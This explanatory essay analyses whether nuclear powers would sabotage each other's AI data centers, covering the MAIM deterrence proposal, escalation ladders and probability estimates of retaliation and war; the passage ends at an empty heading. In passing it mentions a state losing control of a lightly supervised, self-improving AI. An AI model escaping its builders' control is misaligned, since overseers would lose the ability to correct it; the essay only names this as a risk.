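# The escalation risk of sabotaging a nuclear power's AI infrastructure

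## The threat to AI data centers and the terms of the dispute

Companies train advanced AI systems in data centers, which hold many thousands of specialised chips and the power supply, cooling and networks that keep them running. All of this counts as AI infrastructure. Sabotage means deliberately disrupting or destroying it, either by cyberattack or by physical force, which strategists call "kinetic" attack. The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI development, both have nuclear weapons. Since late 2024, a small literature has developed on whether one of them might sabotage the other's data centers to stop it from reaching superintelligence first. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it yet.

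Some Americans want their country to win the AI race and use its lead. Sabotage usually comes up as an objection to this plan. Critics argue that a rival would wreck the project before it finished, and supporters reply that no state would attack American or Chinese data centers because that would risk a major war.

### Why one state's lead would alarm the others

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes two advantages a state could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while their nuclear weapons still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's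 critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would make the nuclear weapons ineffective too, perhaps by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are, or through a missile defense that stops any return strike. Such a monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not effectively resist the state that holds it.

Such an advantage is far from certain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for it. The leap in military capability has to be very fast, since a gradual gain would give other states time to catch up or interfere, and it has to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the second condition would be met, because he thinks countermeasures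 could protect nuclear forces in ways that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence.

The case for a rapid leap in AI capabilities rests on AI doing AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development could fit into a year. By October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were completing, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate was 35%, up from 13%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing code that runs and serves models.

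A state might want sole control out of fear as much as ambition. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of racing mostly argue defensively, saying that if someone is going to hold this advantage, it should not be the adversary. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence.

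A nuclear power feels safe because any attacker has to expect nuclear retaliation. If another state's AI project might take that protection away, the project looks like a threat to the nuclear power's survival, whatever its owners say about their intentions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that a superintelligence could undermine rivals' security if its builder keeps control of it, and everyone's security if the builder loses control.

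*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this situation with a nuclear standoff in a small piece of game theory. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it, D is the destruction that follows if the strike fails, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. Suppose I is negligible. With π at 50%, the prize has to be worth as much as the destruction; at 10%, nine times as much. As π approaches zero the required prize grows without limit, so both sides wait, and waiting means survival. In the AGI race the model removes that safety: whoever gets there first dominates the other side completely, and the loser has no second strike.

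This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of total domination, which anyone who expects missile submarines to survive an AI breakthrough should reject. But a government could act on that assumption even if it were false. A government that accepted it would have to act early, because it would expect to be unable to deter the winner once the system existed.

### The sabotage objection and MAIM

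Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning to argue against plans for dominance. They say that if the racers' assumptions are right, a rival has good reason to attack. They see three ways for a state to race without a significant risk of great-power conflict. The rival might not grasp the stakes, but the argument for racing assumes that states do. The project might stay secret, which its scale makes unlikely. Or the rival might think it can win the race itself, but then the contest is close and the racing state can't count on victory. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a similar objection to the commission's proposal. They picture it as a compound in the American desert, visible by satellite, and they don't expect China to do nothing while it is built.

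Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and the expectation of sabotage discourages such bids. They think this already describes the position of the AI powers. They set out an escalation ladder, which ranks hostile acts from mild to extreme. It starts with espionage against AI developers, followed by covert sabotage that degrades training runs. Next come overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, then kinetic attacks on the same targets. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary.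 They want rivals to explain the ladder to each other in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

Other writers take the danger seriously but are less sure of the remedy. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe nearly the same arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They are unsure how likely or how stable it would be, and they rate its risk of war as high, as they do for an American national project. They worry particularly about "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly past the level its rivals will tolerate, because rivals would have to notice and respond before it ran out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war altogether and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. At the research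 institute RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They trace much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

### Why large training sites are exposed

Large AI training sites are hard to protect. They are big enough to show up in satellite images, and they can't be moved. They also need a great deal of electricity and constant cooling, so damage outside the computer halls can stop the work inside. Because most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centers, losing a few sites could matter a lot.

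Burying a data center would protect it somewhat. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. An underground site would also be harder to cool and expand, and expansion matters because each generation of AI may need far more chips than the last. The longer construction would give rivals more time to interfere, and insiders and hackers would remain a danger.

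This exposure could shrink, though. Barnett and Scher attribute today's visibility to the many thousands of advanced chips needed to train leading systems. If a developer could reach a dangerous capability with a small amount of further training on an existing model, a rival might get no warning and have no obvious target. Damaging a site also would not necessarily end a national program. Rendall and colleagues doubt that eliminating a rival's AI program is feasible, and they say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would achieve this.

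### Deterrence, covertness and the threshold of war

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the other side expects to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens damaging retaliation, which is mainly how a nuclear arsenal deters. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as good security at a data center does. For either kind, Barnett and Scher say the deterring state needs clear red lines that it can monitor and has communicated, the ability and will to carry out its threat, and an opponent who weighs the pros and cons as expected.

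Much of the dispute over data centers is about which of two threats a government would find more believable. The first is the threat of sabotage, which under MAIM is supposed to deter the builder, largely by denial, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start one. The second is the threat of retaliation by the builder's armed forces, including with nuclear weapons, which is supposed to deter the saboteur by punishment. If the saboteur fears retaliation enough, the threat of sabotage is empty and MAIM has little effect.

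Sabotage of an unfinished AI project would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Some of these writers call it "preemptive", a word that strategists often reserve for forestalling an assault already under way. The attack is covert if the sponsor can deny its role, even when the victim notices the damage, as when a power failure halts a training run for a month and nobody can show who caused it.

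The threshold of war is the level of harm above which a state treats an act as an armed attack that it may answer with force. A hostile act below that level is a sub-threshold attack. The victim decides where the threshold is, and the attacker has to guess. MAIM's ladder marks its own thresholds for covert sabotage, overt sabotage and kinetic attack, but none of them is automatically the threshold of war. A government might tolerate a small physical attack, or it might treat hackers destroying its most important training run as grounds for using force.

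Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A state can escalate deliberately to show resolve, or unintentionally by causing more damage than it planned or hitting something the other side values more than the attacker realised.

### Three questions, often run together

Whether sabotage would lead to war depends on at least three questions: whether a rival would attack, whether the victim would retaliate, and whether the exchange would then become a major war.

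An attack may not lead to retaliation, and retaliation may not lead to a major war. The victim might not retaliate because it can't prove who attacked or decides that the matter isn't worth a fight. It might also respond with sabotage of its own, and the conflict might stop there. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a rival puts the chance of retaliation at 50% and the chance that retaliation leads to a major war at 10%, then by its own estimate attacking carries a 5% risk of major war. A government that expects to lose its independence by waiting might accept that risk, though it would frighten one that expects to lose little.

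The answers also affect one another. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the option of a non-nuclear attack could make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. This is a problem for anyone who wants sabotage to be both credible and safe.

The literature is divided on whether a rival would attack at all. Barnett and Scher note that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. They think this especially likely if the rival's leading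 AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

Different answers to these questions lead to three views. Supporters of racing argue that the risk of a major war will keep any state from attacking American or Chinese data centers. Proponents of MAIM hold that rivals would attack if a state seemed close to a decisive lead, and that they could keep the sabotage limited. A third group agrees that attacks are plausible but thinks neither side could count on keeping them limited.

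## The case that fear of war will prevent an attack

According to the first view, sabotage is too dangerous for a rival to try. Anyone who damaged American or Chinese data centers would be attacking a nuclear power, and the war that might follow could be far worse for the attacker than losing an AI race. A government that understood this would hold back, and the leading state could keep building.

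### Who makes the argument

It is hard to find a published claim that no state would ever attack. Authors who want the United States to win the AI race tend to treat deterrence as something it still has to establish. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an influential case for an American lead. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* opens with the claim that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that Aschenbrenner also wants nuclear deterrence against strikes on US data centers. This only implies that fear of war would prevent an attack. Aschenbrenner presumably thinks the threat would work, but he would not need it if he thought nobody would attack.

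In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of the company Gladstone AI are more worried. After interviewing over 100 specialists, they think adversaries would almost certainly try to knock out the data centers behind an American superintelligence project, and that even a cheap attack could set it back by months or years. Since perfect security is impossible, they want security good enough for the United States to identify an attacker, which would make a threat of retaliation credible. On their account, the danger wouldn't deter an attack now, but it might if attackers could no longer hide.

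Sceptics of MAIM come closer to saying outright that fear of war will prevent an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states would behave as MAIM predicts, partly because the state building the AI might be able to deter sabotage. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. But in the later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney put the chance of serious Chinese sabotage at about 60% if China expected to lose nearly all its power.

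Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat in MAIM "just isn't credible". *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), also from RAND, works through three scenarios and judges the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. But a low probability of war is compatible with a good deal of covert sabotage.

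### Why a rival might hold back

Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war, even during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. A state would have to consider an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure worth the risk of starting the first one.

A president would also find it hard to leave an attack on American soil unanswered. The United States went to war after Pearl Harbor and again after September 11, 2001. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now see training an AI as a normal, legitimate activity and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable, so the attacker would look like the aggressor. Because data centers also support the wider economy and the armed forces, Delaney thinks the victim might see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would know carried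 a conventional warhead, so Washington could mistake a limited missile strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

The attacker would take these risks for an uncertain gain. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That number may be too high, since so much computing power sits in a few large sites. Mazarr also doubts that either country would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, since nobody can point to a threshold at which to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". If the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, no single step is an obvious reason to attack. Even a successful attack might only delay the victim, which could rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere, and the attacker would need a way to use the delay.

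A rival that is behind can also hope to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind between 2022 and 2025, and they think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting to put it to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government that planned to follow would want to spy on American laboratories and would have little reason to wreck them.

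This hope depends on how fast AI improves. If AI sped up research tenfold, as Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine, a six-month lag would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. Delaney adds that China has fewer advanced chips and might fall behind even with the same models. But Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, and that Chinese experts for now don't expect China to be at a profound disadvantage soon.

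### Whether AI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a rival's nuclear weapons would still protect it after another state had built superintelligence. If he is right, the rival has much less reason to attack.

He uses North Korea to explain what nuclear weapons changed. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today a modest nuclear arsenal makes North Korea quite secure against invasion. Nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a larger economy and better forces no longer make an invasion safe for the attacker. An AI that brought enormous economic growth or much better battlefield weapons would change this little.

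To undermine nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys essentially all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against the ones that survive. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. Its chance of destroying all of them would be only about 37%. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack that still got through would probably disable the weapons only temporarily.

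Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Missile defenses have to cope with decoys and unpredictable flight paths, and a determined enemy could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. He notes that Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defenses can't stop. This supports the case for restraint, because Russia feared for its deterrent but built a new weapon instead of attacking the program that threatened it. However, American missile defense advanced slowly, and Russia had years to respond.

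Some analysts doubt that countermeasures would keep up. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a nuclear first strike becomes technically feasible if AI makes large space infrastructure far cheaper and speeds up military research. The strike would rely on satellite surveillance, missile defenses in space and better guidance, all known technologies that now cost too much or take too long to deploy at the necessary scale. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the same side. Rivals could see a huge satellite system being deployed and respond to it, unless automated industry built it faster than they could adapt.

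Fearon concludes that the danger of one state gaining a decisive lead isn't great enough to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attack, but he doesn't claim that nobody would attack a data center. Supporters of racing would have trouble using his argument. If superintelligence would leave China's deterrent intact, it would not give the United States the dominance they are racing for. If it would give that dominance, China has the motive to attack that Fearon says it lacks. Advocates who believe in a decisive strategic advantage therefore have to rely on the fear of war alone to prevent an attack.

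### The argument as a decision rule

A simple inequality shows how much that fear has to accomplish. Let L be the loss a state would suffer if a rival dominated it, and W the cost of a major war. Let q be the amount by which an attack would cut the chance of domination, and p the chance that the attack would lead to a major war. If the chance of domination is d without an attack, waiting has an expected cost of dL. Attacking has an expected cost of (d − q)L + pW. Attacking is cheaper only if

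qL > pW

The expected loss from war equals the expected benefit of attacking when the risk of war is p = qL/W. Suppose an attack would cut the chance of domination by 30 percentage points, so q = 0.3, and the state thinks a major war would be twice as bad as domination, so W = 2L. The risk of war then deters the attack only if it exceeds 15%. At the 5% risk in the earlier illustration, the state would attack.

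Other assumptions give very different answers. The table lists the risk of war above which an attack is no longer worthwhile. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Cut in the chance of domination (q) | War as bad as domination (W = L) | War twice as bad (W = 2L) | War ten times as bad (W = 10L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 30% | 6% |

The right-hand column, where even a small risk of war is enough to deter an attack, fits someone who thinks first of the people a nuclear war would kill. A ruling party that expects to lose power either way may be closer to the left-hand column.

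Doubts about AI also lower the threshold. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) name three things a rival might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival thinks each is 50% likely, given the ones before it. It would then put the chance of domination at 12.5%, so q can't be higher than 0.125 even if an attack removes the danger completely. With W = 2L, a war risk just above 6% would deter the attack. If the attack would only halve the danger, a risk of about 3% would be enough.

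The builder can also try to shift these numbers. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its data centers and hides its AI progress. The commitment would raise p, and the other measures would lower q. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Patell and Guest explore the gentler option of convincing rivals that the United States would not threaten their survival even if it could. Such a promise is hard to believe when breaking it might bring enormous gains, although a rival with realistic doubts would need less persuading.

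The rule ignores consequences short of war, such as sanctions or retaliatory sabotage, and it treats a government as one person with settled estimates. If waiting also carries a risk of war, p should include only the extra risk from attacking.

### Where the argument may fail

The most obvious problem is that p varies with the type of attack. Delaney ranks possible attacks from cyberattacks on training runs up to the use of nuclear weapons, and expects the higher-ranked ones to be much less likely. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage large attacks, but he is certain that some limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Strategists call a general form of this problem the stability–instability paradox, in which a nuclear stalemate makes lesser violence seem safer. If W = 2L again, a missile strike with a q of 0.3 and a 30% risk of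 major war would fail the test, because its expected gain is 0.3L and its expected loss is 0.6L. A covert cyberattack with a q of only 0.1 and a 1% risk would pass easily, with an expected gain of 0.1L and an expected loss of 0.02L.

A defender of the argument can reply that the safer attacks also achieve less. Wildeford and Delaney say that cyberattacks alone might not stop a well-funded program. If q is near zero, even a small risk of war is too much. So the argument holds only if no attack is both damaging enough to matter and quiet enough to be safe. Wildeford and Delaney also expect advanced AI to make it harder to identify an attacker. They count this against MAIM, but it helps the saboteur, who has less to fear from retaliation if nobody can tell who attacked.

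A government might also judge L to be nearly total. Patell and Guest accept that a state could consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking to avoid a threat to its sovereignty. Fearon compares nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail even if it is weaker. A state that fears for its survival might accept more risk than one that only wants to keep its lead in AI.

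Whether fear of war prevents an attack depends on what leaders believe, and they may not share Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence. Import AI, a newsletter that covered the RAND research on preventive attack, pointed out that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely. This is a problem for advocates of an American project, because the better they convince governments that the winner will dominate, the larger L looks to Beijing.

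Governments may consider attacking even when they aren't behind in AI. Burdette and Demelash found preventive war relatively more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the think tank Center for a New American Security recommends that Washington rehearse an intervention against a Chinese AGI program, including its timing and means, even though it doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as suggesting military strikes and adds that critics widely call the idea reckless. A think tank's proposal is far from a government's decision, but it shows that people who advise governments are prepared to consider such an attack.

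Fear of war restrains the victim as well. After an attack, it has to decide whether to risk the war that was supposed to deter the attacker, and retaliating won't restore its data center. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so Washington might negotiate, although hawks could win the argument. A saboteur that expects caution will lower its estimate of p. If the chance of retaliation in the earlier illustration fell from 50% to 20%, the risk of major war would fall from 5% to 2%.

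Announcing a red line in advance could make retaliation more believable. But Mueller warns that it also lets an opponent know how close it can safely come, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. Some retaliation would serve the victim's interests anyway, and sabotaging the attacker's AI program is an obvious choice. But a state that is losing the race might welcome that exchange, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter such a state, the victim would have to threaten something worse, and the saboteur may doubt that the victim would dare carry it out.

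## The case that rivals would attack and could keep it limited

A state that is losing the AI race has less reason to hold back from sabotage if the victim might not dare to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect such a state to attack rather than accept domination, starting with attacks mild enough to leave room for a settlement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the idea against critics and explained more fully how the conflict could stay limited.

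### Why a threatened state would act

The original argument, which *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes and disputes, is that rivals will disable a superintelligence project because it endangers them whether or not its builder keeps control. Hendrycks and Khoja add that assurances would not help much. For example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

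Hendrycks and Khoja expect a decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Even a small lead could then grow quickly, which is their answer to the objection that China is only months behind. They say states can't base their security on the hope that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have both described the speed-up this could bring, are wrong. Since people would supervise a recursion only lightly, the state building it might also lose control of it, which would alarm even that state's allies.

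Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, as do military cyber units to prepare attacks on its data centers. Both do this kind of work even when the stakes are low. Spying and preparation are therefore very likely, but a cyber unit can keep an attack ready for years without any leader ordering its use.

Such an order would be easier to justify if norms changed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people now see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Critics at RAND call the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defense against an act of aggression, the bid for total dominance.

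They also think that taking away the option of sabotage could make war more likely. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, a builder that made its data centers impossible to sabotage would not necessarily be safer.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

Unlike mutual assured destruction, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state disrupts a rival's project as soon as it sees the project as an imminent threat, even if nobody has attacked yet. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They therefore think it unfair to judge MAIM by how reliably a victim could retaliate or whether anyone could identify the saboteur.

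The comparison with Iran explains the mechanism well, but it leaves out the main danger. Unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and could use them to respond to an attack.

A threat of this kind deters only if the sabotage is likely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dominance is worth 20 times the cost of the project and that a sabotaged project is a total loss. A builder that expects sabotage to succeed 90% of the time still has a 10% chance of winning 20 times its outlay, so on average it doubles its money. The threat of sabotage alone would deter the builder only if sabotage were more than 95% likely to succeed.

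The threat works better if the builder has something to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja would aim it at especially dangerous steps, above all a recursion, so a builder that avoided them could keep using its data centers for everything else. If that ordinary use were worth five times the project's cost, a 75% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to make restraint the better choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the saboteur has the advantage for now. Data centers are exposed, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the builder would rather spend on staying ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect the arrangement to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a system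 whose stability they can verify.

### How the contest could stay small

In a review of the debate, Delaney notes that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war. A small attack would also show that the attacker is willing to take risks to stop the project, which a diplomatic warning can't do.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider a builder that seems determined to race whatever happens. Its rivals use increasingly severe interference to make their objections clear and show that they are willing to go further. They tie their threats to the riskiest methods of development, which gives the builder a reason to choose safer ones. The builder has to spend money on protection even if the threatened attack never comes. If it carries on despite the early sabotage and refuses to negotiate or open its projects to scrutiny,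 its rivals will know that its intentions are hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

They don't spell out those steps, but steps taken against a builder that had ignored everything else would presumably be close to the top of the escalation ladder. So the contest stays limited only if the builder gives way early or the milder attacks are enough to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that the builder would give way early, because they don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a response.

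Red lines are meant to make clear when a rival would attack. The main example is a huge fleet of fully autonomous AIs engineering the next generation of AI. David Abecassis objects that this process might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that with better transparency states could draw the lines earlier, leaving a wider margin of safety.

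Red lines don't have to be exact to influence behavior. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct affect how people act, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe that uncertainty about a possible nuclear response has helped protect the American power grid from cyberattack. In Delaney's example, Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its jets shot down near NATO territory, but it is more careful than it would be if jets were never shot down. Some lines are too vague to be useful, though, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a bare threat to attack at "AGI" is one of them.

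Recursion is a clearer test than AGI, but Delaney calls it fuzzy too, because of the salami-slicing problem: AI agents could do a growing share of the research with no obvious moment when it becomes fully autonomous.

Drawing mainly on the original paper, Delaney lists measures for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. Companies would build data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. They would also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the companies were doing and still sabotage them with cyberattacks, so they would have less reason to use missiles.

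A drawback of that last measure is that defenses weak enough for a rival government to get through may also let in thieves, including the rogue actors whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep away from dangerous AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspection will eventually replace much of the spying and sabotage. They mention checks on the location of AI hardware and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. Wary rivals would probably not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to build an inspection system and a way to enforce it.

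### Delaney's three estimates

Delaney restates the argument as three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the preceding claims are true. He treats the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur, although he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

| Claim | Estimate | Chance that this and all earlier claims hold |
|---|---|---|
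| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

The result comes from multiplying 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, which gives 0.252.

Delaney uses "near-total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. China would foresee this only if AI improves at a moderate pace. A very fast takeoff might catch Beijing by surprise, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney expects something in between, lasting months to years. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. One commenter on Delaney's essay thinks 70%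 is much too high, partly because Chinese technology executives can always assure the leadership that they are only slightly behind.

The second estimate rests mostly on China's fear for its sovereignty. The United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that it saw as challenging its core interests, and Beijing would not trust it to stop once nobody could resist. However, Delaney notes that the United States might leave China alone even if it had a decisive strategic advantage, because a confrontation could disrupt its trade, divert resources from rapid growth at home or even lead to the destruction of some of its cities. He keeps the estimate at 60% because starting a sabotage campaign would be psychologically hard for leaders and also hard for institutions. Such a campaign would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, but then it would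 be part of a war and could not be said to have avoided one.

For the third, Delaney relies on American reluctance to risk a nuclear war and on the chance of a deal. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But a China worried enough to attack might also accept limits on itself, and Washington could then present its slowdown as a response to safety concerns. However, the United States might keep building in underground or widely scattered data centers. It might also think China was bluffing, because little action followed many of Beijing's past "final warnings".

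Delaney can multiply his estimates for the three claims even if the claims are related, provided each estimate takes the earlier claims as given. He describes the claims as "largely independent", but they would need to be independent only if he had estimated each one separately. He recognises one link between them, that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response.

An invented example shows how much this link could matter. Suppose the United States is equally likely to look firm or yielding. China sabotages, and the United States would back down, each at a rate of 40% in the firm cases and 80% in the yielding ones. Multiplying the two 60% averages would put the chance of sabotage followed by retreat at 36%. The actual chance is 40%, because China attacks more often when Washington is likely to yield. This raises the overall result from 25% to 28%.

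Different estimates change the answer much more. Another commenter on Delaney's essay, who thinks the claims are highly correlated, gives them probabilities of 90%, 95% and 70% for milder forms of sabotage, which multiply to about 60%. For direct strikes and other extreme attacks, the commenter lowers the second probability to 20%, and the product falls to about 13%.

The 25% is the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney describes it as the chance of the delay alone, but his second claim already includes the delay, so on his own numbers that chance is 42%. Neither figure covers the case in which Washington expects sabotage and never races, which would be the best outcome for MAIM.

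### What the estimates imply about war

If the United States backs down 60% of the time after serious sabotage, there is roughly a 17% chance (42% × 40%) that China does serious damage and the United States doesn't give way. That outcome need not mean war, since Washington might rebuild in better-protected sites or sabotage Chinese projects in return. The commenter who gave the higher estimates expects retaliatory sabotage to be attractive, because hawks calling for a wider war would have to win the argument against people who preferred to continue discreet cyber operations.

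The 17% does not cover every possible war. Delaney's second claim would fail if an attack set the United States back only three months or a missile strike missed its target, but either could bring retaliation.

China would care most about the risk of a major war if it attacked. Serious sabotage would carry a 10% risk if a quarter of American refusals led to such a war, and a 20% risk if half did. In the earlier illustration, where an attack cuts the chance of domination by 30 percentage points and war is twice as bad as domination, attacking is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 15%. So on Delaney's estimates, China might attack or hold back, depending on how often an American refusal would lead to war.

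His reasons for the two 60% estimates also depend on opposite attitudes to risk. In his account, China attacks because it will accept great danger to protect its sovereignty, and the United States backs down because it won't accept similar danger for dominance. This could be right, since survival usually matters more to a state than supremacy. But the United States would back down for this reason only if it believed the danger was real. If both sides knew that sabotage would never lead to war, its only reason to back down would be the damage from the sabotage itself.

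Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that sabotage is meant to disrupt the project, which it does whether or not the builder gives in. That reply holds as long as mild sabotage is enough to disrupt the project. If it stops being enough, a state that fears for its survival has a strong reason to escalate.

The same commenter expects a persistent but low-level contest that lasts a few years and then breaks down. If efficiency triples each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, which is cheap enough to hide. The contest could also break down if the builder's defenses became too strong for cyberattacks to work. China might then decide to speed up its own program because it didn't want to escalate further.

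### An American proposal to prepare for intervention

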